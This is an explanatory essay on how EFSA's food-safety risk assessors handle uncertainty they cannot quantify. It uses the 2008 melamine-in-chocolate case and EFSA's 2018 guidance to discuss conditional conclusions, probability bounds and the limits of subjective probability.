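# Conditional conclusions in risk assessment: what assessors report when part of the uncertainty cannot be quantified

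## What risk assessors do, and the melamine case of 2008

Risk assessors use scientific evidence to estimate what harm something could do and how likely that harm is. They rarely have all the evidence they would like, so they also have to report how uncertain their estimate is. They can often express this uncertainty as a number, but sometimes they can identify a gap in their knowledge without knowing how much it matters. They can then make an assumption about the gap and estimate what the risk would be if the assumption were true. They report the result as a conditional conclusion because they don't know whether the assumption is true.

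The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union's scientific adviser on food safety, has written detailed rules for reporting conclusions of this kind. It works under Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law. The European Commission (the EU's executive), the European Parliament and the member states send it questions, and it can also set its own. Panels of independent scientists answer them, on subjects including chemicals in food, plant pests and genetically modified organisms. EFSA assesses risks, but the Commission and the member states decide what to do about them.

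### Who handles the uncertainty

EFSA calls the people who use an assessment decision-makers. Assessors analyse the uncertainty by looking for what they do not know and working out how far it could change the answer. Decision-makers resolve its effect on the decision, meaning they settle whether to act differently because of it. This division of roles comes from the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) defend it on grounds of expertise in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. It takes a scientist to judge how far to trust a measurement of a contaminant, but deciding whether a small chance of harm justifies closing a market means weighing economics, law and social values, on which a toxicologist has no special authority.

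This only works if the assessors give officials enough information about the uncertainty. Suppose they estimate that people take in 10 units of a chemical, and that 20 units is a safe dose. If they add only that there is "some uncertainty", an official has to guess whether the true intake might be above 20, and is less able to judge that than the assessors are. Benford and colleagues therefore want assessors to report the range of possible answers and how likely those answers are. They also warn assessors against using words like "negligible" and "concern", because these words imply both a judgement about how probable the harm is and a judgement that this probability is acceptable, and the second judgement is not the assessors' to make.

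### Probability as a bet

Frequentists reserve probability for things that vary, such as throws of a die or body weights in a population. In their view, there is no probability that a safe dose worked out from rats is also safe for humans, because the answer is fixed but unknown. Many of the uncertainties food safety assessors face are of this kind.

EFSA instead uses subjective probability, a number for how likely a person judges something to be, given what that person knows. Two competent assessors can give different numbers for the same question without either making a mistake, and either may give a different number next year. The numbers have a shared meaning because people can compare them with chances that everyone understands. For example, something that is 50% likely is as likely as heads on a fair coin. The statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage formally defined subjective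 probability in a way that lets assessors legitimately calculate with these numbers, for instance to combine their uncertainty about how toxic a chemical is with their uncertainty about how much of it people eat.

Assessors can give a probability bound instead of an exact probability. An assessor who is unwilling to say "7%" may be willing to say "less than 10%", and that is enough if the decision-maker would do the same thing at any probability below 10%.

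The method needs a well-defined question, which Benford and colleagues explain with a bet. People can bet on the final score of a match because everyone can see at the end who has won the bet. They cannot bet on whether it will be a "good game", because two spectators can watch the same match and disagree. The criterion in EFSA's short guidance document, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, is that it must be possible to determine the true answer "at least in principle", even if doing so is impractical. For example, the mean body weight of the EU population at a given moment is well defined because weighing everyone at that moment would settle it, though nobody will ever do this. The question "Does this child take in more than 0.5 mg of melamine a day for each kilogram of body weight?" is also well defined, but "Is this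 chocolate safe?" is not until somebody says what counts as safe.

### The melamine statement

Melamine is an industrial chemical used in plastics, resins and glues, and it makes food seem to contain more protein than it does. In 2008, high levels of it in infant milk and other milk products caused very severe illness among children in China. The EU already prohibited imports of Chinese milk and milk products, but composite foods containing Chinese milk powder, such as biscuits and chocolate, could still be imported.

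On 19 September 2008 the Commission asked EFSA for urgent advice. Its request acknowledged that it had no evidence, for the time being, of melamine-contaminated food entering the EU, but asked EFSA to assess the "possible (worst-case) exposure" of European consumers. The Commission, as decision-maker, had therefore put a condition into the question before the assessors began work. EFSA (2008) replied with a statement on 24 September.

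EFSA had five days, which was too little time to review how toxic melamine is. It used a tolerable daily intake of 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, which an earlier EU committee had set in the 1980s for melamine that gets into food from plastics. A tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. Melamine mainly damages the kidneys, and EFSA did not know how quickly, so it cautiously applied the lifetime limit even though people might eat the contaminated sweets for only a few weeks.

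For exposure EFSA built theoretical scenarios. The worst case for a child who eats chocolate, as Benford and colleagues set it out, had these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where EFSA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine in the milk powder | 2,563 mg/kg | Highest level reported in Chinese infant formula; EFSA had no data on milk powder |
| Milk powder in the chocolate | 25% | Top of the usual range for milk chocolate, 15–25% |
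| Chocolate eaten in a day | 0.042 kg | Assumed 95th percentile, scaled up from an EU average of 0.014 kg |
| Child's body weight | 20 kg | Standard value |

A kilogram of such chocolate contains about 641 mg of melamine, so 42 grams contains about 27 mg. For a child weighing 20 kg, that is 1.35 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 269% of the tolerable daily intake. Children who also ate a lot of contaminated biscuits could exceed the limit more than threefold. Children who ate average amounts of biscuits, milk toffee and chocolate would stay under it.

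The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all its inputs are assumptions, and the one in the first row of the table matters most. The Chinese authorities had tested 491 batches of infant formula from 109 companies and found melamine in 69 batches, from 22 companies. The figure of 2,563 mg/kg came from one company. Among the other companies with positive samples, the worst batch had 619 mg/kg, and the median of the reported maximum values was 29 mg/kg. If the same calculation uses 619 mg/kg, the child who eats a lot of chocolate reaches 65% of the limit, and with 29 mg/kg the result is about 3%. The alarming result therefore assumes that the milk powder was as contaminated as the worst infant formula reported, that the chocolate contained as much milk powder as chocolate normally does, and that all the chocolate in the child's large daily ration was of this kind. EFSA had no figures for how much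 Chinese chocolate Europeans ate, so it used figures for chocolate in general.

Assessors can put numbers on several of these inputs. In a later exercise, offered purely as an illustration, Benford and colleagues placed the 269% within a range from below 30% to 1,300%. That range still applies only to children who eat chocolate containing contaminated Chinese milk powder, and has no bearing on whether there were any such children in Europe.

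EFSA gave no probability on that point, and it did not use the words "unlikely" or "cannot be excluded". It ended the summary of its statement by noting that it was "presently unknown whether such high level exposure scenarios may occur in Europe", and it repeated this in its press release. EFSA later used the statement in its 2018 rules as an example of how to report a condition openly.

Other parts of the statement are less exemplary. EFSA wrote that estimated exposure "does not raise concerns for the health of adults", wording of a kind its own scientists now discourage, and this case suggests why. EFSA said in its press release that adults would not exceed the tolerable daily intake even in the worst case, but Benford and colleagues, reviewing the calculations, give the highest estimate for an adult as 120% of that limit. If that estimate dates from 2008, somebody had already decided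 that exceeding the limit by 20% was not a concern, a decision that belonged to the Commission.

The result also depended on the assumed limit, the tolerable daily intake, which EFSA later lowered to 0.2 mg per kilogram of body weight. The same child's intake from chocolate is nearly seven times the new limit, and even milk powder at 619 mg/kg puts the child well over it. The caveat at the end of the summary was about exposure, so a reader who took it for the only condition on the result would have missed the assumption about the limit.

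### What the Commission did

The European Commission acted two days after the statement and one week after asking for it. Its *Commission Decision of 26 September 2008* (2008) is an emergency measure under the general food law that treats two groups of products differently.

The Commission told member states to prohibit all imports from China of composite foods containing milk and intended for infants and young children. As far as it knew, nobody was importing such products, but it considered the stakes high if anyone did, because these foods can be a small child's main or only nourishment.

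The Commission chose testing for biscuits, chocolate and similar products, which are a minor part of a varied diet. Member states had to carry out checks, including laboratory analysis, on every consignment from China with more than 15% milk products, and hold it until the results came back. The Commission wrote that, as a precaution, products whose milk content could not be established should be tested too. Authorities had to destroy any product with more than 2.5 mg of melamine per kilogram and check products already on sale. The importers paid for the tests.

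The Commission explained the legal maximum of 2.5 mg/kg by the need for "a large margin of safety". The chocolate in EFSA's worst case would have contained about 250 times as much melamine. A 20 kg child who ate 42 grams a day of chocolate at the legal maximum would take in about 1% of the tolerable daily intake at the time.

In the preamble, the Commission described EFSA's worst case and said that children in that scenario could exceed the limit. It left out EFSA's statement that it did not know whether the scenario could occur. The closest the Commission came to acknowledging this uncertainty was its own remark that composite products "might have reached" the EU's markets. Someone who read only the legal text would not learn that EFSA had declined to say how likely the worst case was.

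Still, the measures suit a decision-maker who does not know whether contaminated chocolate is on its way. The tests would catch any that arrived, and the authorities would destroy it before a child could eat it. If none arrived, importers would lose some money and time. The tests also produced the evidence that EFSA had lacked. Member states had to report bad results through the EU's rapid alert system and good ones every two weeks, so that the Commission could reconsider the measures.

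Member states found it very hard to establish how much milk a product contained, which made the 15% threshold close to useless. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 October 2008* (2008) removed the threshold and required authorities to test all composite products from China that contained milk, including animal feed. After member states reported high melamine levels in Chinese soya products, and melamine in a raising agent, the Commission extended the controls to those as well. The October decision stayed in force until December 2009.

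By then part of the unknown condition had turned out to be true, since contaminated food had reached European shops. FoodNavigator's *Commission tightens rules on Chinese products further* (2008) reported in mid-October that British tests had detected melamine in batches of White Rabbit sweets from China on sale in supermarkets, and that the sweets and koala biscuits had been recalled in France. These few recalls do not establish whether any child had eaten enough contaminated food, at a high enough concentration and for long enough, to match EFSA's worst case.

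The question of whether the worst case could be found in Europe that September passes the betting test, because somebody with enough laboratories could have tested the chocolate, weighed what children ate and settled the bet. The question was therefore clear enough for EFSA to give a probability, but EFSA had five days and very little evidence, and it said that it did not know. One official could read that as one chance in ten and another as one in ten million, and the Commission had to write a law without knowing which was closer. The case raises the question of what assessors should say about a condition when they cannot give its probability.

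## EFSA's rule: quantify, then state the assumptions or decline to conclude

EFSA set out its rule in January 2018, in the guidance and the longer supporting opinion by Benford and colleagues. Assessors must give a probability or a probability bound that covers as many of the identified uncertainties as they can. They must describe any uncertainties they cannot include, state what they have assumed about them, and make clear that the probability holds only if those assumptions are true. Sometimes the result is not worth offering as advice, and the assessors report that they cannot conclude.

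The rule applies to every EFSA assessment, including urgent ones with a deadline of a few days. Assessors can choose methods that suit the time they have, but they cannot leave uncertainty out.

### How the rule took shape

EFSA's earlier advice, an opinion its Scientific Committee adopted in 2006, covered only uncertainty in estimates of what people eat. The committee recommended that assessors work in tiers, first describing uncertainties in words, then calculating with single values, and then with probabilities. The 2018 rule is compulsory and covers all of EFSA's work.

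EFSA first drafted the new guidance as a single document. It revised the draft after a public consultation, then had every panel and unit try it on at least one assessment during a trial year. At a workshop after the trial, EFSA decided that assessors needed something much shorter, so it put the practical instructions into a 39-page guidance document and the reasoning into a 282-page opinion.

In the opinion, Benford and colleagues list more than twenty objections to putting numbers on uncertainty, taken from the consultation, the trial and the academic literature, and reply to each. They defend using numbers in most of their replies. One objection is that quantifying uncertainty takes a lot of data, and they answer that expert judgement is enough if there is at least some relevant evidence. Another is that numbers look too precise, and they answer that an assessor who feels this way should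 give a wider range.

Benford and colleagues partly accept some of the objections. Assessors had said that they could not give a probability for some uncertainties. Benford and colleagues maintain that every well-defined question has a probability in principle, but they accept that experts may be unable to give it, and EFSA provides the conditional conclusion for these cases. Other assessors had said that officials want to hear "safe" or "not safe". Benford and colleagues reply that assessors can say so without giving a probability, provided that everyone has agreed how certain "safe" has to be. They also concede that nobody can give a probability if there is no evidence at all, but they add that nobody can draw a scientific conclusion in that case either.

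### From a list of uncertainties to one probability

Assessors begin by listing what they do not know, using a checklist of common problems for each part of the assessment. Problems with the data include missing studies, inaccurate measurements and extrapolation from one population to another. Problems with the methods include omitted factors and doubts about the model's structure. Benford and colleagues advise against spending long on classifying problems, since the checklist is meant to help assessors find them.

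Assessors leave some uncertainties off the list because decision-makers have already accepted them. For products that need approval before sale, assessors often follow a standard procedure, which may include a default factor of 100 to allow for differences in sensitivity between animals and people and among people. Decision-makers have accepted this procedure, so assessors only have to check whether anything about the case is unusual. Similarly, if decision-makers have agreed to base an EU-wide decision on data from a few member states, assessors do not have to work out how typical those states are.

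The assessors then pick out the uncertainties that could change the answer most. They should quantify these separately and combine them by calculation, because people are often bad at combining probabilities in their heads.

In the guidance, Benford and colleagues give an example in which the calculation needs only two probability judgements. Assessors calculate people's daily intake of a chemical by multiplying its concentration in a food by the amount of the food eaten each day. If they judge that there is a less than 10% probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg, and a less than 5% probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day, they can conclude that there is a less than 15% probability that intake exceeds 2 mg a day.

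The 2 mg comes from multiplying 10 by 0.2. If neither input exceeds its figure, the intake cannot exceed 2 mg, so an intake above 2 mg means that at least one of them does. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

P(intake > 2) ≤ P(concentration > 10) + P(consumption > 0.2) < 10% + 5% = 15%

The assessors can report "less than 15%" without knowing how the two uncertainties are related. Uncertainties are dependent if learning more about one would change an assessor's view of the other, and assessors often don't know whether they are. Suppose the two probabilities are exactly 10% and 5%. The probability that at least one input exceeds its figure is 14.5% if the uncertainties are independent, 10% if consumption is too high only when the concentration is also too high, and 15% if the two are never too high together.

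However, a bound that allows for every possible relationship between the uncertainties is often loose. With ten inputs, each with a 10% probability of exceeding its figure, the same sum gives "less than 100%", which is almost useless to the decision-maker. Assessors who want a tighter bound have to say how their uncertainties are related, and may need a statistician's help.

The calculation also leaves things out. For example, the food survey may have missed some people, or factors other than the two inputs may matter. Assessors can account for this by adjusting the 15% by judgement, perhaps to 20%. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to stick too closely to a number they have already seen. They suggest that assessors discuss what could justify a bigger change before settling on an adjustment.

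Alternatively, assessors can make a second calculation. Suppose they judge it less than 5% likely that everything they left out would more than double the intake. Adding this to the 15% gives a probability of less than 20% that the true intake exceeds 4 mg a day. This is more rigorous than adjusting the first result by judgement, but it requires a model of how the quantified uncertainties combine with those left out. Benford and colleagues consider it less useful for yes/no questions in the opinion, because experts would probably decide what the final probability should be and then work backwards from it.

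Assessors who are short of time can skip the calculations and make one judgement about all the uncertainties together. This is the quickest and roughest method. They can start with it and do more careful work only if the uncertainty looks large enough to affect the decision.

One could object to any of these methods that the final judgement is itself uncertain, as is any judgement about that uncertainty, and so on without end. The opinion's practical answer is for assessors to widen the range until it also covers their doubts about their own judgement. They can leave the calculated figure unchanged only if they have good reason to think the remaining uncertainties would make no difference, and they must document that reason. Benford and colleagues describe simply ignoring those uncertainties as "at worst negligent".

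### The approximate probability scale

Assessors who find it hard to choose a single number can pick a range from a scale that EFSA adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 99–100% | Almost certain |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
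| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
| *Over 50%* | *More likely than not* |
| *0–100%: unable to give any probability* | *Inconclusive, cannot conclude, or unknown* |

Assessors should choose the probability range first, then use the term that matches it. They can combine several ranges or set their own. When they give a range, they judge that the probability would fall inside it if they spent longer working it out.

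Benford and colleagues suggest that assessors who feel very uncertain start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges that the evidence makes hard to believe. An assessor who can cross out only the top two rows can still say "less than 95%". If assessors cannot cross out anything, they have no probability to give and should report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

"About as likely as not" is a substantial claim because it rules out probabilities below 33% and above 66%, which may be all that an official needs. An assessor whose range is 0–100% has not ruled out any probability, so choosing the middle of the scale, though it may be tempting, would overstate what they know.

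Assessors should use the scale to express how sure they are, not how many people a chemical harms. For example, they could report a 1–5% probability that more than 10 people in 1,000 will fall ill, where the percentage describes their uncertainty and the 10 in 1,000 describes the harm.

The guidance tells assessors to put the verbal term before the number, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". A year later, *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) reversed the order because English speakers interpret such statements more consistently when the number comes first. It also told EFSA's press officers to write "66–90% certain" so that readers would not mistake an expert judgement for a frequency.

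### What assessors must report about the rest

Sometimes assessors cannot quantify an uncertainty because the question is too vague to have a probability. Even when the question is clear, an assessor may have no basis for judging the size of the uncertainty. In the opinion, Benford and colleagues treat this as a limit on what a particular assessor can do with the evidence available at the time. Another assessor might be able to quantify the uncertainty, or the same assessor might after another year of research.

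Benford and colleagues disagree with scholars who follow the economist Frank Knight and define uncertainty as unquantifiable, keeping the word "risk" for what people can quantify. They point out that Knight was also willing to call uncertainty "subjective" probability and risk "objective" probability, and EFSA uses subjective probability.

Suppose that the food in EFSA's example is bread, and that brewers make beer from the same grain. Nobody has tested the beer. The assessors know of no research on what brewing does to the chemical, and they cannot rule out any amount in the beer. They can still use what they know about bread to report a less than 20% probability that people take in more than 4 mg a day, but they must state that this assumes beer contains none of the chemical.

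In the guidance, Benford and colleagues warn that assessors who make no explicit assumption about an uncertainty make an implicit one, often that it has no effect. If the assessors in this case had not mentioned beer, they would in effect have assumed that it contributed nothing, because leaving it out of the sum gives the same answer as entering it as zero.

The assessors could instead have assumed that beer is as contaminated as bread, much as EFSA assumed the worst about milk powder in 2008. Benford and colleagues leave the choice to the assessors. The assessors can't choose the most likely assumption, because that would require a judgement about probability, which they have said they cannot make.

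For each unquantified uncertainty, the assessors must then report six things:

| What they must report | What they could write about beer |
|---|---|
| Where it arises | The estimate of intake covers bread but not beer |
| Its cause | Nobody has tested beer made from this grain |
| How it affects the result, but not by how much | Any of the chemical in beer would add to people's intake |
| Why it is difficult to quantify | There is no research on what brewing does to the chemical |
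| The assumption they have made | Beer contains none of the chemical |
| What could reduce it or help to quantify it | Tests on a sample of beers |

EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a short tutorial for its assessors, repeats this list. The details can go in the body of the assessment, but the summary must briefly describe the uncertainty alongside the probability. Officials could not be expected to discover that the assessors had left beer out. Once they know, they can ignore the omission, pay for the tests, or act as a precaution.

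Officials may even control the condition. For example, if assessors cannot predict how many farmers will obey a new rule, they may have to assume that farmers will obey it. The officials who enforce the rule can help make that assumption true.

EFSA's instructions to its press officers fit conditional conclusions less well. Hart and colleagues list eight ways in which assessors express uncertainty, such as a precise probability, a range of probabilities or a description in words, but they do not list conditional conclusions separately. They do tell press officers to state any conditions clearly, and give the example of an assessment that assumes consumers will fully follow dietary advice. However, they also tell press officers to make clear that the conclusion takes account of every uncertainty they mention, so that readers do not think the uncertainties undermine it. A press officer who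 mentioned beer and followed both instructions would have to say that the conclusion depends on an assumption about beer and also, falsely, that the assessors had already allowed for that uncertainty.

### Why assessors cannot write "negligible"

Benford and colleagues forbid assessors to use any word that implies how large or how probable the effect of an unquantified uncertainty is. For example, assessors may write that if beer contains the chemical, drinking it would add to people's intake, but they may not call the addition "minor" or "large", or say that it is "likely" or "unlikely".

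They argue that assessors who leave an uncertainty out of the probability are claiming that they can say nothing, even approximately, about how much it might change the conclusion. An assessor who leaves out beer but calls its contribution negligible can evidently say something about it, and so should include it in the probability, at least roughly.

This requirement is manageable because EFSA accepts bounds and does not require exact figures. An assessor who calls an event unlikely presumably believes its probability is below 50%, and can say so. The word "minor" takes a little more work, because the assessor must first restate it as a well-defined claim, for instance that beer adds less than 0.5 mg a day, and then say how probable that claim is.

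The same reasoning applies to the word "conservative", which assessors often use to describe an assumption that errs on the side of safety. If the assessors in the example assumed that beer was as contaminated as the worst bread and called this conservative, they would be implying that the actual contamination is probably lower. In the opinion, Benford and colleagues say that choosing a conservative assumption, like calling a risk negligible, involves judging both a probability and its acceptability. An assessor who knows nothing about the beer cannot judge even the probability.

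Assessors may still say that something is possible. They should tell decision-makers plainly that they do not know how probable their assumptions are, or how different the outcome might be if they are false. Hart and colleagues later added that assessors who cannot give a number must state that the probability cannot be assessed.

The ban's weakness in practice is that an assessor who has written "unlikely" can comply by deleting the word. This takes much less effort than working out a bound, which is what Benford and colleagues want. The resulting report understates what the assessor knows, and the official who receives it has no way to tell.

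The two documents also define unquantified uncertainty differently. The opinion limits it to uncertainties that assessors are unable to include in their probability, while the guidance's glossary adds those that they "choose not to include". The argument for the ban works only for the narrower definition. Assessors who left something out to save time may have a good idea of how much it matters, and the ban would then stop them from reporting it. They must explain why they found the uncertainty difficult to quantify, which should expose such cases if they do so honestly.

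### Conditions that assessors do not list

Even an assessment with no unquantified uncertainties depends on the scientific knowledge available at the time, on which experts did the work and how long they had, and on there being no important factor that nobody has thought of. Benford and colleagues call this general conditionality, because it applies to every assessment. An assumption about beer adds a further conditionality to a particular assessment, which they call case-specific.

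Assessors must list the case-specific conditions. They do not have to mention the general ones, because decision-makers should know about them and allow for them. The opinion suggests that decision-makers could do this by treating a new kind of problem differently from one that scientists have studied for decades, and by giving assessors more time and money when more depends on the answer.

How hard the assessors look determines whether a factor is reported as a condition or remains one of the unknown factors that every assessment is subject to. A careful team that thinks of beer has to report it as a condition, but a careless team that never thinks of it has nothing to report. The careless team's report then looks less conditional, although both reports depend equally on what is in the beer. EFSA tries to prevent this with its checklist and its procedures for choosing experts, but a reader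 who finds no assumptions listed still has to trust that the assessors searched properly.

### When assessors should decline to conclude

Hart and colleagues describe two situations in which an assessment is inconclusive. In one, the assessors cannot quantify their uncertainty at all, or judge that the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. They then report that they cannot conclude and describe the uncertainties in words.

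In the other situation, officials or the law require a yes or no answer, as they do for many products that need approval. Assessors cannot be completely certain, so they answer yes or no only when they have what EFSA calls practical certainty, a probability so close to 0% or 100% that the decision-maker can treat the question as settled. Otherwise, they report that they cannot conclude.

EFSA does not set a figure for practical certainty. It leaves that to decision-makers, because how much certainty is enough depends on the costs and benefits of the decision. In the opinion, Benford and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers often cannot specify a level in advance, and suggest that assessors could then give results for several levels and let them choose later. An assessor who writes "safe" when nobody has agreed on a level has in effect chosen one for the decision-maker.

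Unquantified uncertainties make practical certainty harder to reach. Suppose officials have set the threshold for it at 95%, and the assessors are 99% sure that a product is safe if an assumption about it is true. Since they don't know how probable the assumption is, they cannot say that the product is 95% likely to be safe. They could give an unconditional "yes" only if the officials agreed to accept the assumption.

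The words "cannot conclude" therefore cover very different states of knowledge. At the same 95% level, a team that puts the probability that a product is safe at 90–95% has to report that it cannot conclude, and so does a team that has no idea how likely the product is to be safe. An official who knew which team had written the report might well act differently, perhaps by asking the first team for one more study. Hart and colleagues want assessors to document the basis for an inconclusive result in the body of the report or an annex, so readers should be able to find this information there.

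Hart and colleagues had little research to guide them on communicating results of this kind. They reviewed 57 papers on communicating uncertainty and found material on six of their eight forms of expression, but none on the inconclusive assessment.

Assessors may also decide not to offer a conditional conclusion they could have given. Benford and colleagues ask them to consider whether the conclusion is justified as scientific advice or whether they should report that the assessment is inconclusive, but give no test for deciding. It is hard to see how assessors could devise a good one, because the obvious test is whether the assumption is probably true, and they have already said that they have no idea how probable it is.

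## The view that every well-defined uncertainty can be given a probability or a bound

EFSA lets assessors leave an uncertainty out of their probability if they cannot judge it. On a stricter view, they never need to do this, or to make their conclusions conditional on what they left out, because they can always give a well-defined uncertainty a probability or at least a bound. If a question is too vague for that, they should define it better.

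### Betting on what is left over

The risk analyst Roger Cooke takes a position close to this one in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (2014). Scientists often describe the future climate as "deeply" uncertain, meaning that nobody can quantify the uncertainty. Cooke thinks some of this uncertainty is shallow because it comes from undefined terms and careless wording, and scientists can remove it by saying what they mean.

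For the rest, he relies on Savage's account of subjective probability, which starts from choices between bets. If someone prefers a bet that pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup to one that pays the same if the United States wins, they think France is more likely to win. Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. For instance, the choice must stay the same when the prize gets bigger, or when both bets also pay out if Belgium wins.

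An assessor who is willing to choose between bets could treat the untested beer from EFSA's bread example in this way, even without data. Suppose the question is whether a litre of the beer contains more than 1 mg of the chemical. She can choose to win a prize if a laboratory finds that it does, or the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If only one ball is red, she may bet on the beer, and if 90 are red, she will probably bet on the urn. If she switches at about 20 red balls, her probability is about 20%.

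She may find some of the choices too hard. If she prefers the beer when there are 5 red balls and the urn when there are 40, but cannot decide for numbers in between, she has given a range of 5–40%.

The policy scholar Andy Stirling has objected that nobody can give probabilities without a full list of the possibilities. Benford and colleagues reply that only the answer in question has to be well defined. The assessor can bet that the amount is more than 1 mg without listing every way the chemical could get into beer. However, Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate the probability of possibilities they have not spelled out.

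Cooke himself points out an exception. Bets cannot reveal how probable he thinks it is that he will clean his cellar next week, because he would clean it to win a $1 million prize. Some conditions in risk assessments likewise depend on the choices of the people being advised. If a conclusion depends on whether officials enforce a rule, the assessors can bet on what the officials will do, but those odds are of little use to the officials, who would learn more from being told what happens if they enforce the rule and what happens if they don't. The exception does not apply to the beer, because nobody's decision changes what is already in it.

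### The judgement that a decision implies

Assessors who decline to judge a condition leave the judgement to officials. Benford and colleagues argue that whatever officials then do about the condition implies a view of how much it matters, and that such judgements "generally would be better made by assessors", at least when the uncertainty is scientific.

It is possible to work out how strong the implied view is. Take the earlier example in which assessors are 99% sure that a product is safe if an assumption is true, and officials have set practical certainty at 95%. Call the probability of the assumption *q*. If the product is unsafe whenever the assumption is false, then

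P(safe) = 0.99 × *q*

and this reaches 95% only if *q* is at least 96%. If the product would still have an even chance of being safe when the assumption is false, *q* has to be at least 92%. An official who approves the product and keeps to the threshold has therefore treated the assumption as very probable, perhaps without noticing. Assessors who could not say how probable the assumption was might still have been able to say whether it was more than 96% probable, and that is all the official needed.

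The official's task gets harder with each added condition. Cooke discusses a 2010 report on climate change by the US National Research Council, whose main conclusion rests on six statements, each with a probability of at least 80%. If each is exactly 80% probable, the probability that all six are true could be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related. An official who accepts six assumptions because each looks fairly safe could easily be wrong that all six are true.

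Still, a decision may imply very little about how probable officials think a harm is. The Commission's order to test Chinese chocolate in 2008 would have made sense across a wide range of probabilities, because testing cost little compared with the harm it could prevent. Officials may also be following a legal rule, such as one that forbids approval until the applicant has shown that a product is safe, in which case their decision is not evidence of what they believe.

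The argument matters most when the decision is close, because the official's guess about the condition may then settle it. But the assessors will guess better than the official only if they know something relevant. For example, a toxicologist who knows nothing about brewing can judge the beer no better than the official can.

### What Frank Knight wrote

Benford and colleagues answer the followers of Frank Knight with an argument from Cooke. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for cases where people can divide the outcomes into equally probable alternatives, as with dice. Where people have only partial knowledge, he wrote, "the conception of an objectively measurable probability or chance is simply inapplicable". Economists have cited such remarks to support the claim that nobody can put probabilities on climate change.

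Cooke complains that these economists did not read as far as the next chapter, where Knight accepts "subjective" probability as a name for uncertainty. The two passages are compatible, because in the first Knight rules out only objective measurement. According to Cooke, Knight did not know how to measure subjective probability. The philosopher Frank Ramsey first showed how to measure it from people's choices in 1926.

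Cooke's reading refutes the claim that uncertainty is unquantifiable by definition, at least if that claim rests on Knight's authority. It does not show that an assessor can always produce a useful number. Knight named subjective probability but gave no way to measure it, so anyone who thinks that every uncertainty has a usable probability must rely on Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage for the argument.

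### Bounding what nobody can estimate

Under a milder version of the view, assessors do not have to estimate an uncertain factor if the conclusion still holds when they give that factor its worst possible value.

Suppose assessors want to know whether someone who eats 200 g of spinach a day takes in more than a limit of 1 mg of a pesticide a day. They judge that there is a less than 3% probability that the leaves, as sold, contain more than 5 mg/kg on average. People wash spinach before they eat it, and nobody has measured how much of the pesticide this removes. The intake is

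intake = concentration × 0.2 kg × fraction left after washing

Washing cannot add pesticide, so the fraction left is at most 1, and the intake cannot exceed 1 mg unless the concentration exceeds 5 mg/kg. Therefore

P(intake > 1 mg) ≤ P(concentration > 5 mg/kg) < 3%

This is true whether washing removes all of the pesticide or none. The assessors know almost nothing about washing, yet they can report "less than 3%" without making it conditional on washing having any effect. In the guidance, Benford and colleagues describe this type of calculation for models in which raising an input always moves the result in the same direction.

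The method works only if the worst value still gives a reassuring answer. If the leaves contained 20 mg/kg, the intake from unwashed spinach would be 4 mg. Washing would have to remove more than three-quarters of the pesticide to bring the intake below the limit, and nobody knows whether it does. Officials who acted on the 4 mg might ban a food that was safe to eat. Benford and colleagues therefore want officials to know how likely the true value is to be less harmful than a cautious estimate, and how much less harmful it could be.

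A factor that can raise the intake is harder to deal with. Suppose the people who eat the spinach also drink an untested herbal tea, and the assessors cannot rule out any amount of the pesticide in it. If the tea contains none, the probability of exceeding the limit is still less than 3%. If it contains a lot, these people are almost certain to exceed the limit. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the assessors had put the probability for spinach alone at exactly 2%, the range would be 2–100%, because the tea cannot reduce anyone's intake, but that would still hardly help an official.

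There is always some physical limit, but it may be much too high to be useful. If the milk powder in EFSA's worst case for chocolate had been pure melamine, the child's intake would have been more than 1,000 times the tolerable daily intake. An assessor could argue for a lower bound because a dealer has to leave a good deal of milk in the powder to pass it off as milk, but powder that was half melamine would still have put the child at more than 500 times the tolerable daily intake.

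A bound low enough to be useful would have to be a probability bound, such as a probability below 5% that the powder contained more than 3,000 mg/kg. To give such a bound, an assessor has to make the kind of judgement that the worst-case method was supposed to avoid. So for factors that can raise the risk, the milder version often needs the same expert judgement as the stricter one, though the judgement can be rougher.

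Cooke objects to ranges of probability. If an expert gives a 10–50% probability that melting ice sheets will raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100, Cooke sees no reason why the expert should not spread probability over that range and report the average. Those who use such ranges reply that this treats a lack of precision as if it were a probability. Cooke also cites a 1983 guide in which the US nuclear regulator warned that simple ranges generally give unrealistic results when analysts carry them through a long calculation. The same problem arises when analysts add up EFSA's bounds over many inputs. But an official who only wants to know whether a probability is below 10% can use "less than 3%" without an average.

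### Numbers without evidence

An assessor who knows nothing about the beer will still choose between it and the urn if pressed, and her choices will produce a number. But that number may depend more on the interview than on the beer.

Suppose she has no evidence and spreads her belief evenly over the options she is given. If the interviewer asks whether the beer contains the chemical, she gives a probability of 50% that it does. If the interviewer instead offers "none", "a trace" and "a lot", she gives each option a third, so her probability that the beer contains the chemical rises to 67% even though she has learned nothing new about beer.

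Her 50% would also look the same as the 50% of a colleague who had tested 1,000 batches and found the chemical in half of them. One more test would barely change the colleague's figure but could change hers a great deal, so an official deciding whether to pay for tests would want to know which of them had given the figure.

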